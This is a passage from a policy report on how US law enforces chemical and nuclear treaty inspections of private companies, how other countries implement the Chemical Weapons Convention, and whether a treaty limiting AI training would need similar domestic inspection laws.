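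The 2006 act gives companies stronger protection against public disclosure. It exempts all information the government acquires under the act or the Protocol from Freedom of Information Act requests, not only confidential business information. It also omits the 1998 act's duty to disclose information in the national interest.

But the 2006 act gives a company less help in recovering its losses if its secrets leak. It has neither the special right to sue in section 103 of the 1998 act nor the rule that makes the government disprove a well-supported claim. The company would have to rely on general law, such as the constitutional right to compensation when the government takes private property, and prove that the leak came from the inspection.

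## How often have these penalties been used?

The federal government has published one penalty order under the inspection and reporting rules of the 1998 act. In March 2011, Geomet Technologies, a subsidiary of the contractor Versar, agreed to pay $35,000 to settle charges that it had failed to declare chemicals and keep records, not that it had turned inspectors away.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts such orders online in *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations*. In late 2025, almost 26 years after BIS issued its first regulations for the chemical industry, the page's only entry was the Geomet order, dated March 24, 2011, and listed as case CWCR-1. The page had the same single entry in February 2013. BIS seems to have kept the website up to date, because it had added a May 2025 case to the neighboring list of companies accused of cooperating with foreign boycotts.

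### The Geomet case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011* summarizes the charges. The bureau accused Geomet of willfully failing to declare that it was storing a chemical from part A of Schedule 1, the part that includes sarin and mustard gas. It also alleged that Geomet failed to declare that it made and consumed a chemical from part B, which covers precursors, and consumed a Schedule 2 chemical. The remaining charges were for missing records of what Geomet had stored and used.

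BIS counted eight violations, all of the kind that section 405 covers. Congress set a maximum of $5,000 per violation in 1998, which would have limited the total to $40,000. Geomet paid $35,000. The penalty was small mainly because of the statutory limit. Two weeks earlier, TW Metals had agreed to pay $575,000 for 49 unlicensed exports of titanium alloy and aluminum bar, or nearly $12,000 per violation, compared with $4,375 for Geomet.

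BIS and the State Department jointly signed the settlement with the company. Because the case settled, it did not produce a ruling on what "willfully" means or how far section 405 reaches. BIS's summary also leaves out the quantities involved and, more importantly, whether the agency learned of the problem through its own checks, an inspection, a tip or a confession.

### Cases that would not be on the list

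The list covers only civil orders under the chemical regulations, so it would not include a criminal conviction for obstructing inspectors or a penalty under the 2006 act. The best-known prosecution under the 1998 act, that of Carol Anne Bond, was not about inspections.

BIS publishes the criminal convictions that result from its investigations. In fiscal year 2011 it counted 39, mostly for illegal exports and none for violating the 1998 act. Several were for false statements under section 1001, which also covers false chemical declarations. Three people on that year's list were convicted only under section 1001, and none of them went to prison, though the maximum sentence is five years. One received eight months of home confinement, another 180 days of home detention, and the third probation.

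That covers only one year out of more than 25, so it doesn't rule out a prosecution for obstruction in another year. Warrants are even harder to trace. BIS's accounts of its treaty work in fiscal years 2011, 2022 and 2023 mention no refusals or warrants, but these are short summaries of the agency's achievements and may have left out a refusal that ended with a warrant and an uneventful inspection.

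### How many inspections have there been?

A low number of penalties means little unless we know how often companies had the chance to break the rules. Later figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, and its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, a 2025 paperwork filing.

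| Period | Declarations and reports from industry | Chemical inspections at sites BIS handles | IAEA visits involving BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2011 | From 569 facilities and trading companies | 23 | 2 |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 518 filings | 10 | None mentioned |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 617 filings | 14 | None mentioned |
| Annual figures in the 2025 filing | 654 filings | 21 | Not covered |

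The table does not show whether more companies are filing, because the 2011 figure counts companies and sites while the others count documents, and one site may file several. The 2025 filing gives a total of 675, but that includes the 21 inspections. There were few inspections in 2022 because of the pandemic, and the OPCW was behind on its inspections worldwide that year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had marked the 100th inspection of American industry by January 2009. The four later years in the table bring the total to at least 168. The true total is probably about twice that, because the table omits most of the years since 2009. BIS has not published a penalty for obstructing any of these inspections.

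There is much less evidence from nuclear inspections. BIS took part in two complementary access visits in fiscal year 2011, and its reports for 2022 and 2023 describe the paperwork it sent to the IAEA but mention no visits. Other agencies handle the sites they regulate, so visits may have taken place without BIS. But if the IAEA asks to enter only a few private sites, the lack of a well-known obstruction case under the 2006 act is almost no evidence of whether its five-year sentence works.

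### What happened to the first seven companies

Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied the first seven American companies to go through a chemical inspection. Its September 13, 2000 testimony, *Arms Control*, examined whether the companies had kept their trade secrets, whether they had suffered bad publicity, and what the inspections had cost them. At the time, negotiators were discussing inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and Congress was considering how those inspections might affect drugmakers, farms and breweries.

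The companies had generally been able to protect their secrets, which GAO credited partly to safeguards in the Convention and American law. It found no company hurt by bad publicity, although some had told the public much more about their inspections than others.

The companies reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000. GAO attributed some of this variation to differences between the sites and some to companies counting different things. The top figure is therefore hard to interpret, but it was more than four times the maximum civil penalty for a day of obstruction, then $25,000.

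GAO warned against drawing conclusions from so few companies. The testimony is also limited as evidence about enforcement, because refusals were not among its three subjects. It is mainly useful here because it undercuts the most obvious motive for refusing, the fear of losing trade secrets. Critics had predicted before ratification that inspectors would take them, but the early inspections gave companies little reason to believe this.

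Reported costs have since fallen, either because inspections cost less or because companies count the costs better. In the 2025 filing, the average cost to a company was $11,928, and hosting the inspection cost the government another $24,731. The company figure may be too low, because the filing's assumed 577 hours of work per inspection would cost about $32,600 at its rate of $56.52 an hour.

### Why are there so few cases?

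The best explanation for the lack of obstruction cases is that companies consent to inspections. A company that refuses a routine inspection will probably face a warrant within days, and even $32,600 is less than the current maximum penalty of $48,119 for one day of obstruction. BIS also makes it easier to agree by visiting sites in advance to help them prepare and by helping to protect confidential information during the inspection. This help was probably useful in fiscal year 2011, when most of the companies inspected had never been through an inspection before.

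The penalties may still be useful. Some companies may consent only because they know that refusing would lead to a warrant and a fine. Even if every company consented, that alone would not show whether the penalties deterred refusals or whether nobody thought about them.

Deterrence, at least by fines, is a weaker explanation for the shortage of reporting cases. The maximum penalty for failing to file a declaration is $9,624, less than the average cost that companies report for an inspection. A company that stayed off the inspection list by filing nothing could save money even if it were certain to pay the fine. Prosecution is a more serious threat. Many chemical companies also need export licenses from BIS and have good reason not to antagonize it. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 4,036 license applications for items it controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

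The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be settling minor problems with warning letters. In fiscal year 2011 it issued 227 of them across its enforcement work and completed only 47 administrative cases. In a speech that year, a BIS official gave the outcomes of 226 cases, closed the year before, in which companies had reported their own possible export violations. BIS found no violation in 19 percent, sent only a warning letter in 67 percent and imposed administrative sanctions in 6 percent, so about 7 percent of the cases with a violation ended in sanctions.

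Those were export cases, and companies that report their own violations can expect gentler treatment. BIS has not published a comparable breakdown for chemical declarations, but it is probably not much harsher on a plant that files its form three weeks late than on a company that ships goods abroad without a license.

Some violations surely go unnoticed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells companies that routine inspections are based on declared activity, so the OPCW would not select a plant that declares nothing for one. BIS would have to find such a plant some other way, and its resources for that look modest. In the 2025 filing, BIS budgets for three full-time employees to process declarations and estimates that it asks companies for compliance information about 50 times a year. It has no exact count because it lacks an electronic system for tracking these requests.

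Other government data would help only partly. Environmental reporting rules do not cover all the relevant chemicals, and BIS notes that they apply to manufacturers but not to companies that process or consume chemicals. A company that bought and used a Schedule 2 chemical without declaring it, as BIS accused Geomet of doing, could easily be missing from the environmental records too.

BIS may also be choosing not to pursue violations it knows about. A chemical case requires work from both BIS and the State Department and brings in a few thousand dollars per violation. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the agency's civil and criminal penalties for calendar year 2025 at about $324 million, more than 9,000 times what Geomet paid. An official deciding where to send investigators would have a strong reason to choose other cases. The Geomet case shows that BIS will act when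 the chemicals are dangerous enough, but it is the only such case BIS has published.

Consent probably explains most of the record on inspections. For declarations, the most likely explanation is a mix of lenient treatment, low priority and undetected violations, but public information gives no good way to tell how much each contributes.

### Why the list cannot show how often companies break the rules

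A violation appears on the list only if BIS detects it, pursues it and obtains an order. The expected number of orders is therefore the number of violations times the share that BIS detects times the share of detected violations that end in an order. The list gives only the number of orders, not these three factors.

If BIS detected every violation and always obtained an order, one order would mean one violation. If it detected one violation in ten and penalized 7 percent of those, as in the export disclosures, one order would correspond to about 143 violations (1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.07)). The one-in-ten detection rate is invented, but nothing BIS has published rules it out.

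The government could help explain the lack of obstruction cases by publishing how many companies refused consent and how many warrants it sought, which are records it should already have. If no company refused, consent explains the lack of cases. If some did, it would matter whether any kept refusing after a judge issued a warrant.

BIS could publish how many declarations were filed late or corrected each year, how many of these led to warning letters, and how many cases it referred to the State Department. Many warning letters and few referrals would suggest that BIS was lenient. If BIS had referred many cases and only one order resulted, that would suggest cases were stalling at the State Department.

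Estimating undetected violations would require new work, because they are not in the files. BIS could randomly sample companies that filed nothing but belong to industries that often use listed chemicals, and compare their purchases with the declaration thresholds. Even a few dozen checks would give a rough estimate of how many companies should be filing but are not.

Deterrence would be the hardest to test. Because the maximum penalties have only kept pace with inflation, researchers can't compare the present with a period of much higher or lower fines. They could instead ask compliance managers whether they know what the penalties are. If most don't, the size of the fine is very unlikely to be why their companies comply.

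## Have other countries passed matching laws?

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have passed some law to carry it out, but fewer have one that opens private plants to inspectors. By July 31, 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported implementing legislation, and 118 had reported complete rules on access to facilities.

### What the OPCW counts

Those figures come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The OPCW compares each member's laws with a list of "initial measures" that every member needs. These measures include the weapons bans, penalties, controls on listed chemicals, a National Authority and the power to issue regulations.

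| Members reporting | 2013 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all the initial measures | 107 | 128 | 130 |
| Laws covering some of them | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| No legislation, or no information | 47 | 29 | 27 |
| Complete rules on inspectors' access | 95 | 114 | 118 |
| Partial rules on inspectors' access | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The OPCW lists access for inspectors among the "additional" measures for members with chemical weapons or plants they must declare, not among the initial measures. A country can therefore have complete legislation by the OPCW's main count and still have no law that gives inspectors access to factories.

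In 2025, 63 members had not reported even partial rules on access. Many of them probably have no plants to declare, so they would not expect routine inspections. But they could still face a challenge inspection, and they would then have only days to find a legal basis for entry.

The numbers depend on what governments report about themselves. In 2025, 136 members answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. Only nine of the 27 members in the "no legislation" group replied.

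Some of the older figures are hard to believe. In 2013, 177 OPCW members reported having rules for the initial declarations of industrial sites, but only 142 reported having any implementing legislation. The number reporting declaration rules had fallen to 159 by 2025, probably because the OPCW had started to question inconsistent answers. The OPCW can also check some claims directly, since 159 members have sent it the text of at least part of their laws. But officials may never have used some of these laws.

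### Slow progress since 2004

Fewer than 64 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 158 members had laws making the banned activities a crime, according to GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004). OPCW officials blamed a shortage of legal expertise and money. The members had just adopted a plan to help countries pass the necessary laws by 2005.

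They missed that target badly, and 47 members still had no reported legislation in 2013. The share with complete basic laws has risen from under 40 percent in GAO's count to 67 percent in 2025, but the comparison is rough because the OPCW adopted new criteria in 2013.

The OPCW's own series is more consistent and shows an increase from 107 members to 130 in 12 years, just under two a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 would need about 33 more years. Of the 27 members with no reported law, 25 say they have a draft. Some members told the OPCW that their drafts had stalled for years.

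The Defense Department complained that GAO had not considered how much risk each country without a law posed. GAO replied that the department had offered no criteria for judging that risk. The complaint was reasonable, because a missing law matters more in a country with hundreds of chemical plants than in one with none. But a country without controls could attract someone who wanted to avoid them.

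The OPCW has mostly responded by helping governments legislate. Its staff review draft laws and pair experienced governments with those still drafting. In the year to July 2025, they also hosted four decision-makers from one country to persuade them that legislation mattered. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) call for more legal assistance tailored to each country, and for governments to consider funding the civil society groups that provide it. They work for such groups, so their employers could benefit from that funding. Legal help should speed up drafting, but it will do less to pass a finished bill that a parliament does not consider urgent.

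### Two templates for national laws

Governments drafting such laws can work from the sample clauses in the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), although the OPCW describes them as illustrations, not a model law.

Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman, two of the contributors to the 1992 study on inspections and the US Constitution, produced an older template. They assembled a prototype statute from laws that members had already passed and put it in an implementation manual. Tanzman's employer, Argonne National Laboratory, supported the work under a US government contract. They wrote the prototype mainly for countries with no chemicals or plants to declare, and presented it at a seminar in Beijing after a similar presentation in Nairobi the year before (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000, *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation*).

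| | 1998 act | OPCW kit | Prototype statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company does not answer a request for consent | Counts as a refusal | Counts as consent | A judge may issue a warrant if a refusal is likely |
| Warrant for a routine inspection | Judge must issue it if the affidavit covers a detailed list | Judge must issue it if the Convention's conditions are met | Judge may issue it if the site qualifies and entry is necessary |
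| Search during a challenge inspection | Consent, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause | Same rule as for a routine inspection | Court order, or imminent danger, with facts suggesting evidence of a violation |
| Lawsuit to stop the inspection | Possible | An appeal does not delay the inspection | Not allowed until the inspection is over |
| Obstruction | Up to one year in prison | An offense, with the penalty left blank | Prison, with no length given |
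| False declaration | No separate offense; section 1001 applies | An offense, according to a footnote | A fine or court order |

The kit specifies when a refusal becomes a crime, which the 1998 act leaves open. Under the kit's obstruction clause, a person who withholds consent commits no offense unless a judge has issued a warrant. The American law is best read the same way, but the rule is explicit only in the kit.

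In most other respects the kit is tougher on companies. It requires them to open their records, provide the information inspectors ask for and allow monitoring instruments on the premises. Unlike American law, it doesn't require probable cause for a contested challenge inspection. A judge would have to approve an inspection that met the Convention's conditions, even if the accusing country had kept its evidence secret.

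The kit makes it an offense to fail to comply with the declaration rules, including the duty to keep records. According to a footnote, this "for example covers the submission of false or misleading information". A court would apply the clause and not the footnote, so a country that copied only the clause could face an argument like the one over section 405. The government would have a stronger case than under section 405, because filing a false figure is more clearly a failure to "comply" with the declaration rules than a failure to "submit" a report.

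The OPCW's kit lets each country choose the penalty and the required state of mind, from intent to gross negligence. Two countries could therefore adopt the kit word for word and still punish the same conduct very differently.

The prototype explicitly covers false declarations, providing for a court order or a fine against anyone who "deliberately refuses to provide information or documents or who makes false declarations". Its authors changed their approach after the 1992 study, which proposed allowing many inspections without a warrant and preventing courts from blocking them. The prototype requires consent or a warrant, except in an emergency, but keeps the ban on lawsuits that would delay an inspection.

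### How national laws differ

The prototype borrows from enacted laws, so it shows roughly how members had handled inspections by 2000. Tanzman and Kellman changed some wording to make the borrowed passages fit together, and countries may have amended their laws since.

**United Kingdom.** Britain, like the United States, has separate laws for the two treaties: the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000. The prototype's ban on lawsuits comes from section 25 of the 1996 act. An owner who thinks an inspection is unlawful therefore has to let it finish before going to court. The section also provides for police to help when the inspectors' government escorts ask.

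*Measures to Implement the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 1999) reports that Britain punished a failure to report only if it was intentional or reckless. It also lists Britain among the countries where a company officer could be liable for poorly supervising subordinates. The reporting system is in regular use, and Britain sent the OPCW its forecasts of 2026 activity at Schedule 2 and 3 sites on September 23, 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

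Canada's rules on entry resembled the American ones. Under section 15 of the Canadian law, inspectors needed a warrant or the consent of the person in control of the site. A judge could issue the warrant after hearing only from the government, if sworn information showed that the place met the conditions for inspection, that entry was necessary, and that the person in control had refused entry or probably would.

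That list is much shorter than the one in section 305 of the 1998 act. Canada also allowed entry without a warrant in urgent circumstances, if the government met the conditions for one but could not practically get it in time. Section 305 has no such exception.

Section 80 of the Australian law made it an offense to intentionally or recklessly make a materially false or misleading statement to an inspector or anyone else carrying out a function under the act. A manager who gave an inspector a guess at a production figure, knowing it might well be wrong, could be guilty. American prosecutors would have to rely on section 1001 and prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

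Section 79 separately punished people who interfered with monitoring equipment to stop it from working properly. Australia also let the occupier of a site exclude the observer whom the accusing country may send to a challenge inspection. That protects the occupier from a foreign government's representative, but it also prevents the accusing country from seeing how thoroughly the inspectors worked.

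**Italy.** The prototype used Article 12 of the Italian law for obstruction, under which anyone who hampered an inspection faced a prison sentence. Under the prototype, police officers in the escort team then report the obstruction to the district attorney, who must order the inspection to go ahead by force. In the United States, officials would go to a judge instead.

In 1999, Tanzman and Kellman wrote that most members prohibited obstructing inspectors, giving false information and tampering with monitoring equipment. They must have meant most of the members that had passed laws, because GAO found in 2004 that more than 60 percent of all members had not made even the weapons bans enforceable against individuals.

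The laws also differed on negligence and the right to refuse to answer questions. Germany punished companies that negligently failed to report, while Australia and New Zealand, like Britain, required intent or recklessness. Germany let people refuse to answer questions if the answers could expose them to prosecution. New Zealand made them answer, but prosecutors could use the answers against them only in a case about lying. New Zealand's rule gets inspectors more information but makes any later prosecution somewhat harder. That seems worthwhile for a treaty whose main purpose is to find out what a plant is making.

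Countries also differed on when to hold a company responsible. Tanzman and Kellman found that most, including Australia, South Korea and Malta, punished a company if a senior official had directed the violation. American courts can hold a company responsible for what an ordinary employee does on the job. If a shift supervisor locked out inspectors without telling anyone senior, an American company could face charges that a company in one of those three countries might avoid.

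### The same refusal in three countries

Suppose a chemical company owns identical plants in Italy, the United States and an OPCW member country with no inspection law. OPCW inspectors arrive at each plant for an authorized routine inspection, and each manager refuses to let them in.

Under Italian law as of 2000, the Italian manager could go to prison for hampering the inspection. The American manager has committed no offense yet, but could face up to a year in prison for refusing again after a judge issues a warrant. The manager in the third country may have broken no law. The police might find a general offense that fits, but the government could not rely on that.

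All three governments must give the OPCW the same access. The third would breach the Convention because of a private company's decision that the government had no clear power to overrule. Its only dependable options would be to persuade the company or to pass a law after the inspectors had left.

A weak law can also keep an inspection from being scheduled. The OPCW chooses sites for routine inspection from members' declarations, and a government that cannot require companies to report may not know what to declare. By October 2003, nearly a third of members had failed to submit their annual declarations on time. The OPCW told GAO that such delays made it hard to plan inspections and track transfers of chemicals. Missing laws were probably only part of the cause, since many of the national offices responsible for declarations also lacked staff and money.

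Tanzman and Kellman argued that clear inspection laws reduce a chemical company's risk and make it more likely to build a plant in a country that has them. This is plausible for large manufacturers, which need export markets and want predictable rules, but much less convincing for a business with something to hide, which might prefer a country with no inspection law.

Even good laws can become outdated when the treaty changes. Members added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had legal effect in only 82 of the 193 members. Another 12 were working on it, and 99 had not acted or had not reported doing so. A law that refers to the Convention's list can update automatically, but one that reprints the list must be amended. Until then, a company there might have no duty to declare a newly listed chemical,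 even though its government must report it to the OPCW.

### Did other countries copy the American exceptions?

Critics of the 1998 act feared that other members would copy its presidential veto over inspections and its ban on sending samples abroad. But the inspection clauses in the two templates, the OPCW kit and the prototype, contain neither exception, and both templates provide for taking and analyzing samples.

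Another government could still have borrowed either idea from the United States for its own law. The OPCW's figures would not necessarily show this, because they record only whether a member reports complete or partial rules on access and do not list the exceptions. Researchers would have to read the laws to find out, starting with the 118 that members report as complete.

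## Would an AI treaty need laws like these?

An AI treaty would almost certainly need laws like these in the United States if it let international inspectors into private data centers or laboratories. Voluntary agreements, contract terms, government-run computing sites and remote monitoring could make visits rarer or easier to arrange, but none would reliably get inspectors into a site if the company refused, and most would need legislation of their own. Existing AI laws punish some false statements, and the European Union also punishes companies that refuse access to their models, but none of these laws gives international inspectors any rights.

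### The argument for a national law

A treaty limiting AI would bind governments, but private companies own most of the relevant computers and employ most of the relevant researchers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 very large companies, because few others can afford the chips and electricity. An international inspector at one of their data centers in Texas would have only the powers that American law provides, and without a new law could only ask for permission to enter.

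If an AI company did not agree to an inspection, the government would normally need a warrant, because AI is not among the industries the Supreme Court has exempted from that rule.

Existing law would give a judge little basis for issuing a warrant for an AI treaty inspection. Training a very large AI model is not a crime, so a criminal search warrant would rarely be available, and an administrative warrant normally depends on a law that authorizes the inspections. The government could therefore owe another country an inspection and have no legal way to provide it.

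Negotiators could try to avoid this problem by making the right of entry self-executing. The warrant requirement would still apply, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The treaty would also lack penalties, since lawyers generally accept that only Congress can create a federal crime.

A president could look for authority in older laws instead. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, to make companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A treaty partner would have little reason to rely on a reporting requirement that the next president could quickly cancel.

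The argument is weaker for governments that can order a company to cooperate without going to court. Such a government could comply without a detailed statute, although other members might still want one as evidence of its commitment.

### What treaty proposals ask of national law

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers AI far smarter than humans a threat to human survival. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

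The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to keep it in a facility declared to a new international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The body would coordinate continuous monitoring of these facilities, possibly with inspectors on site. Companies could still own the chips, so many of the monitored sites would be private.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act as a precedent for restricting private industry to meet a treaty commitment. They write that the act and the Commerce Department's regulations "ensured U.S. entities were in compliance", but no one can show this, because the government has published no estimate of undetected violations. Their other example is the Clean Air Act, which Congress amended to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol.

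Article IX has the draft's clearest rule on domestic law. Each country must create or empower an agency to penalize prohibited AI research, and must pass or amend statutes where the penalties require it. The version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same requirement.

But this duty covers only research. The draft does not require countries to punish people who obstruct inspectors or falsify a register of chips, though it does require countries to protect whistleblowers who report falsified declarations. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap. A general duty to carry out the verification arrangements would give governments a reason to punish these acts anyway, but some might not.

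Other parts of the draft would be very hard to carry out in the United States without a law on access. A company could not start a training run between the two thresholds until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. Countries would have 120 days to find their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would have 24 hours to open a site to a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive. A delay like the one before Congress passed the 1998 act would make the draft's deadlines impossible to meet.

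The draft's challenge inspections would threaten American companies less than they first appear to. The council that approves them would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The government would most need a way to enforce its decision if a company refused an inspection that the government had already agreed to.

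Some proposals start with national law. Belfield proposes that governments require companies to give notice of large training runs and open their data centers to audits. An international agency would later harmonize and monitor these national rules. Belfield contrasts this with an earlier proposal for an international body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Certification would spare companies most visits from foreign inspectors, but it would make national law even more important, because the body would judge how well each country regulated its own industry.

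Countries may not need a formal treaty to align their AI rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards that governments write into their own laws. On that model, each country would still have to pass its own AI rules.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would ideally cover private and public developers, with audits and a requirement that companies report harm caused by AI. Only national law could impose that requirement on a private company.

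### Could companies simply volunteer?

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is the best current test of a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) called the American approach self-regulatory.

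The accord does have deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, under dates announced in early December, the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

This approach has the advantage of speed. If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while the United States took eight and a half years after signing the Additional Protocol to pass the 2006 act. Consent also removes the need for a warrant, and an agreement among six companies can cover much of the most advanced AI development in the United States. The record of chemical inspections is also encouraging, since the government has never reported penalizing anyone for obstructing one.

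However, the chemical companies were already subject to a law against obstructing inspectors, so their record cannot show what they would have done without one. An AI company that has only promised to allow audits can withdraw that promise when an audit becomes expensive or threatens to reveal something damaging, and companies that never made the promise are not bound by it.

The accord also differs from a treaty inspection because its auditors work for the companies that hire them, while treaty inspectors have to convince other governments. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary cooperation could convince them. They argue that if monitoring were voluntary, some chip owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

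Secrecy would make this distrust worse, because a foreign government could hardly rely on safeguards it was not allowed to read. The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the framework was confidential and urged President Trump to publish it.

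Voluntary programs still carry some legal risk for companies. If a company knowingly gives a federal agency false information about an audit, section 1001 can apply even though the company volunteered the information. Section 1001 is less likely to cover a lie told only to a private auditor, unless the company expects the auditor to pass it to the government.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. That would make it more useful for a treaty, especially if the new rules let officials choose the auditors and punish companies that misled them.

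### Contracts and licenses

The government could also require leading AI companies to admit treaty inspectors as a term of future contracts, and it could add that term without waiting for Congress. In May 2026, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight of these companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

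Cold War inspections offer some support for this idea. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a Utah plant owned by the private company Hercules. Hercules made rocket motors for American missiles, so it had a strong interest in satisfying its main customer.

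But those inspectors mostly watched what left the plant. They could weigh and scan vehicles, but Scher and colleagues note that the continuous monitoring did not let them enter the site. AI inspectors would often need more access, because inspecting trucks that leave a data center would reveal almost nothing about what its chips are computing.

A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. If a contractor turned inspectors away, the government could end the contract or sue for breach, but the refusal would not be an offense. A company close to a major advance might give up a government contract to keep its work secret. The 1998 act's ban on making contractors waive their constitutional rights covers only the chemical treaty, but courts might still object if the government demanded a waiver for inspections unrelated to the contract.

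Belfield suggests licensing companies to accumulate the latest AI chips only if they accept regulation. For a company that depends on those chips, losing the license could be far worse than a fine.

However, buying AI chips inside the United States requires no general federal license. Export controls let BIS attach conditions to chips that go abroad, but extending this to domestic sales would probably take an act of Congress. Even then, threatening to withhold new chips would not get inspectors into a building that already had enough. License conditions therefore look more like a useful part of implementing legislation than a replacement for it.

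IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site checks of exported chips as effective but labor-intensive. It suggests that private auditors could help if BIS accredited them, though no accreditation system exists yet.

Scher and colleagues give two examples of American industries that already accept constant inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. These examples make permanent inspectors at data centers seem less strange, but in both industries the inspectors are there because Congress passed a law.

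### Government-run computing sites

If the government owned the most powerful computing sites, no private owner could turn inspectors away from them. The government could open its own buildings to inspectors without a warrant and make cooperation a condition of working there. Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit.

Belfield outlines one version, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train the most advanced models at highly secure facilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more limited arrangement, in which rival countries would jointly check and trust one data center that could analyze sensitive information without revealing it to either side.

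A full government takeover would need authorization from Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without legal authority, even to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Scher and colleagues note that the government could take private property for public use if it paid compensation, but Congress would have to authorize the spending.

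Congress would also have to ban companies from training large models elsewhere, and inspectors would need to check that companies obeyed, which would again take them into private buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors would still have many sites to check even after the government took over the largest computers.

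Belfield expects new AI institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. A treaty might need to work sooner, while most of the computers are still privately owned.

### Monitoring from outside the building

The case for remote monitoring is strongest for very large data centers, which use as much electricity as a small city and are visible from space. Given the Supreme Court's ruling on aerial photographs in *Dow Chemical*, satellite images should raise few constitutional problems. Governments can also compare a site's power use with what its owner claims to do there.

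Smaller sites are much harder to monitor this way. Scher and colleagues rated how well different methods would help foreign governments find chip clusters. The power figures below are the number of chips times 700 watts, the consumption of one H100, and leave out cooling and other equipment.

| H100 chips at the site | Power for the chips | Time needed to reach the draft's training ban | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | On-site inspection |
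|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | About 1 day | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | About 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not listed as useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | About 4 months | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | About 2 years | Not listed as useful | Not listed as useful | Somewhat useful |

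The 1,000-chip site is the most worrying case. Its chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many companies could easily afford, and it could exceed the training limit in under two weeks. Neither satellites nor power data would reliably reveal it.

When remote monitoring finds a suspicious building, inspectors may still have to go inside. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter, because smelters use enough electricity to hide a data center. A smelter owner with nothing to hide could reasonably ask what law required them to let inspectors in.

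Satellites also cannot show what a known data center is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring another country's computations without its cooperation is of limited use. They think countries could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing special verification hardware inside data centers.

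Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to combine several methods. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six possible layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
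- national intelligence work.

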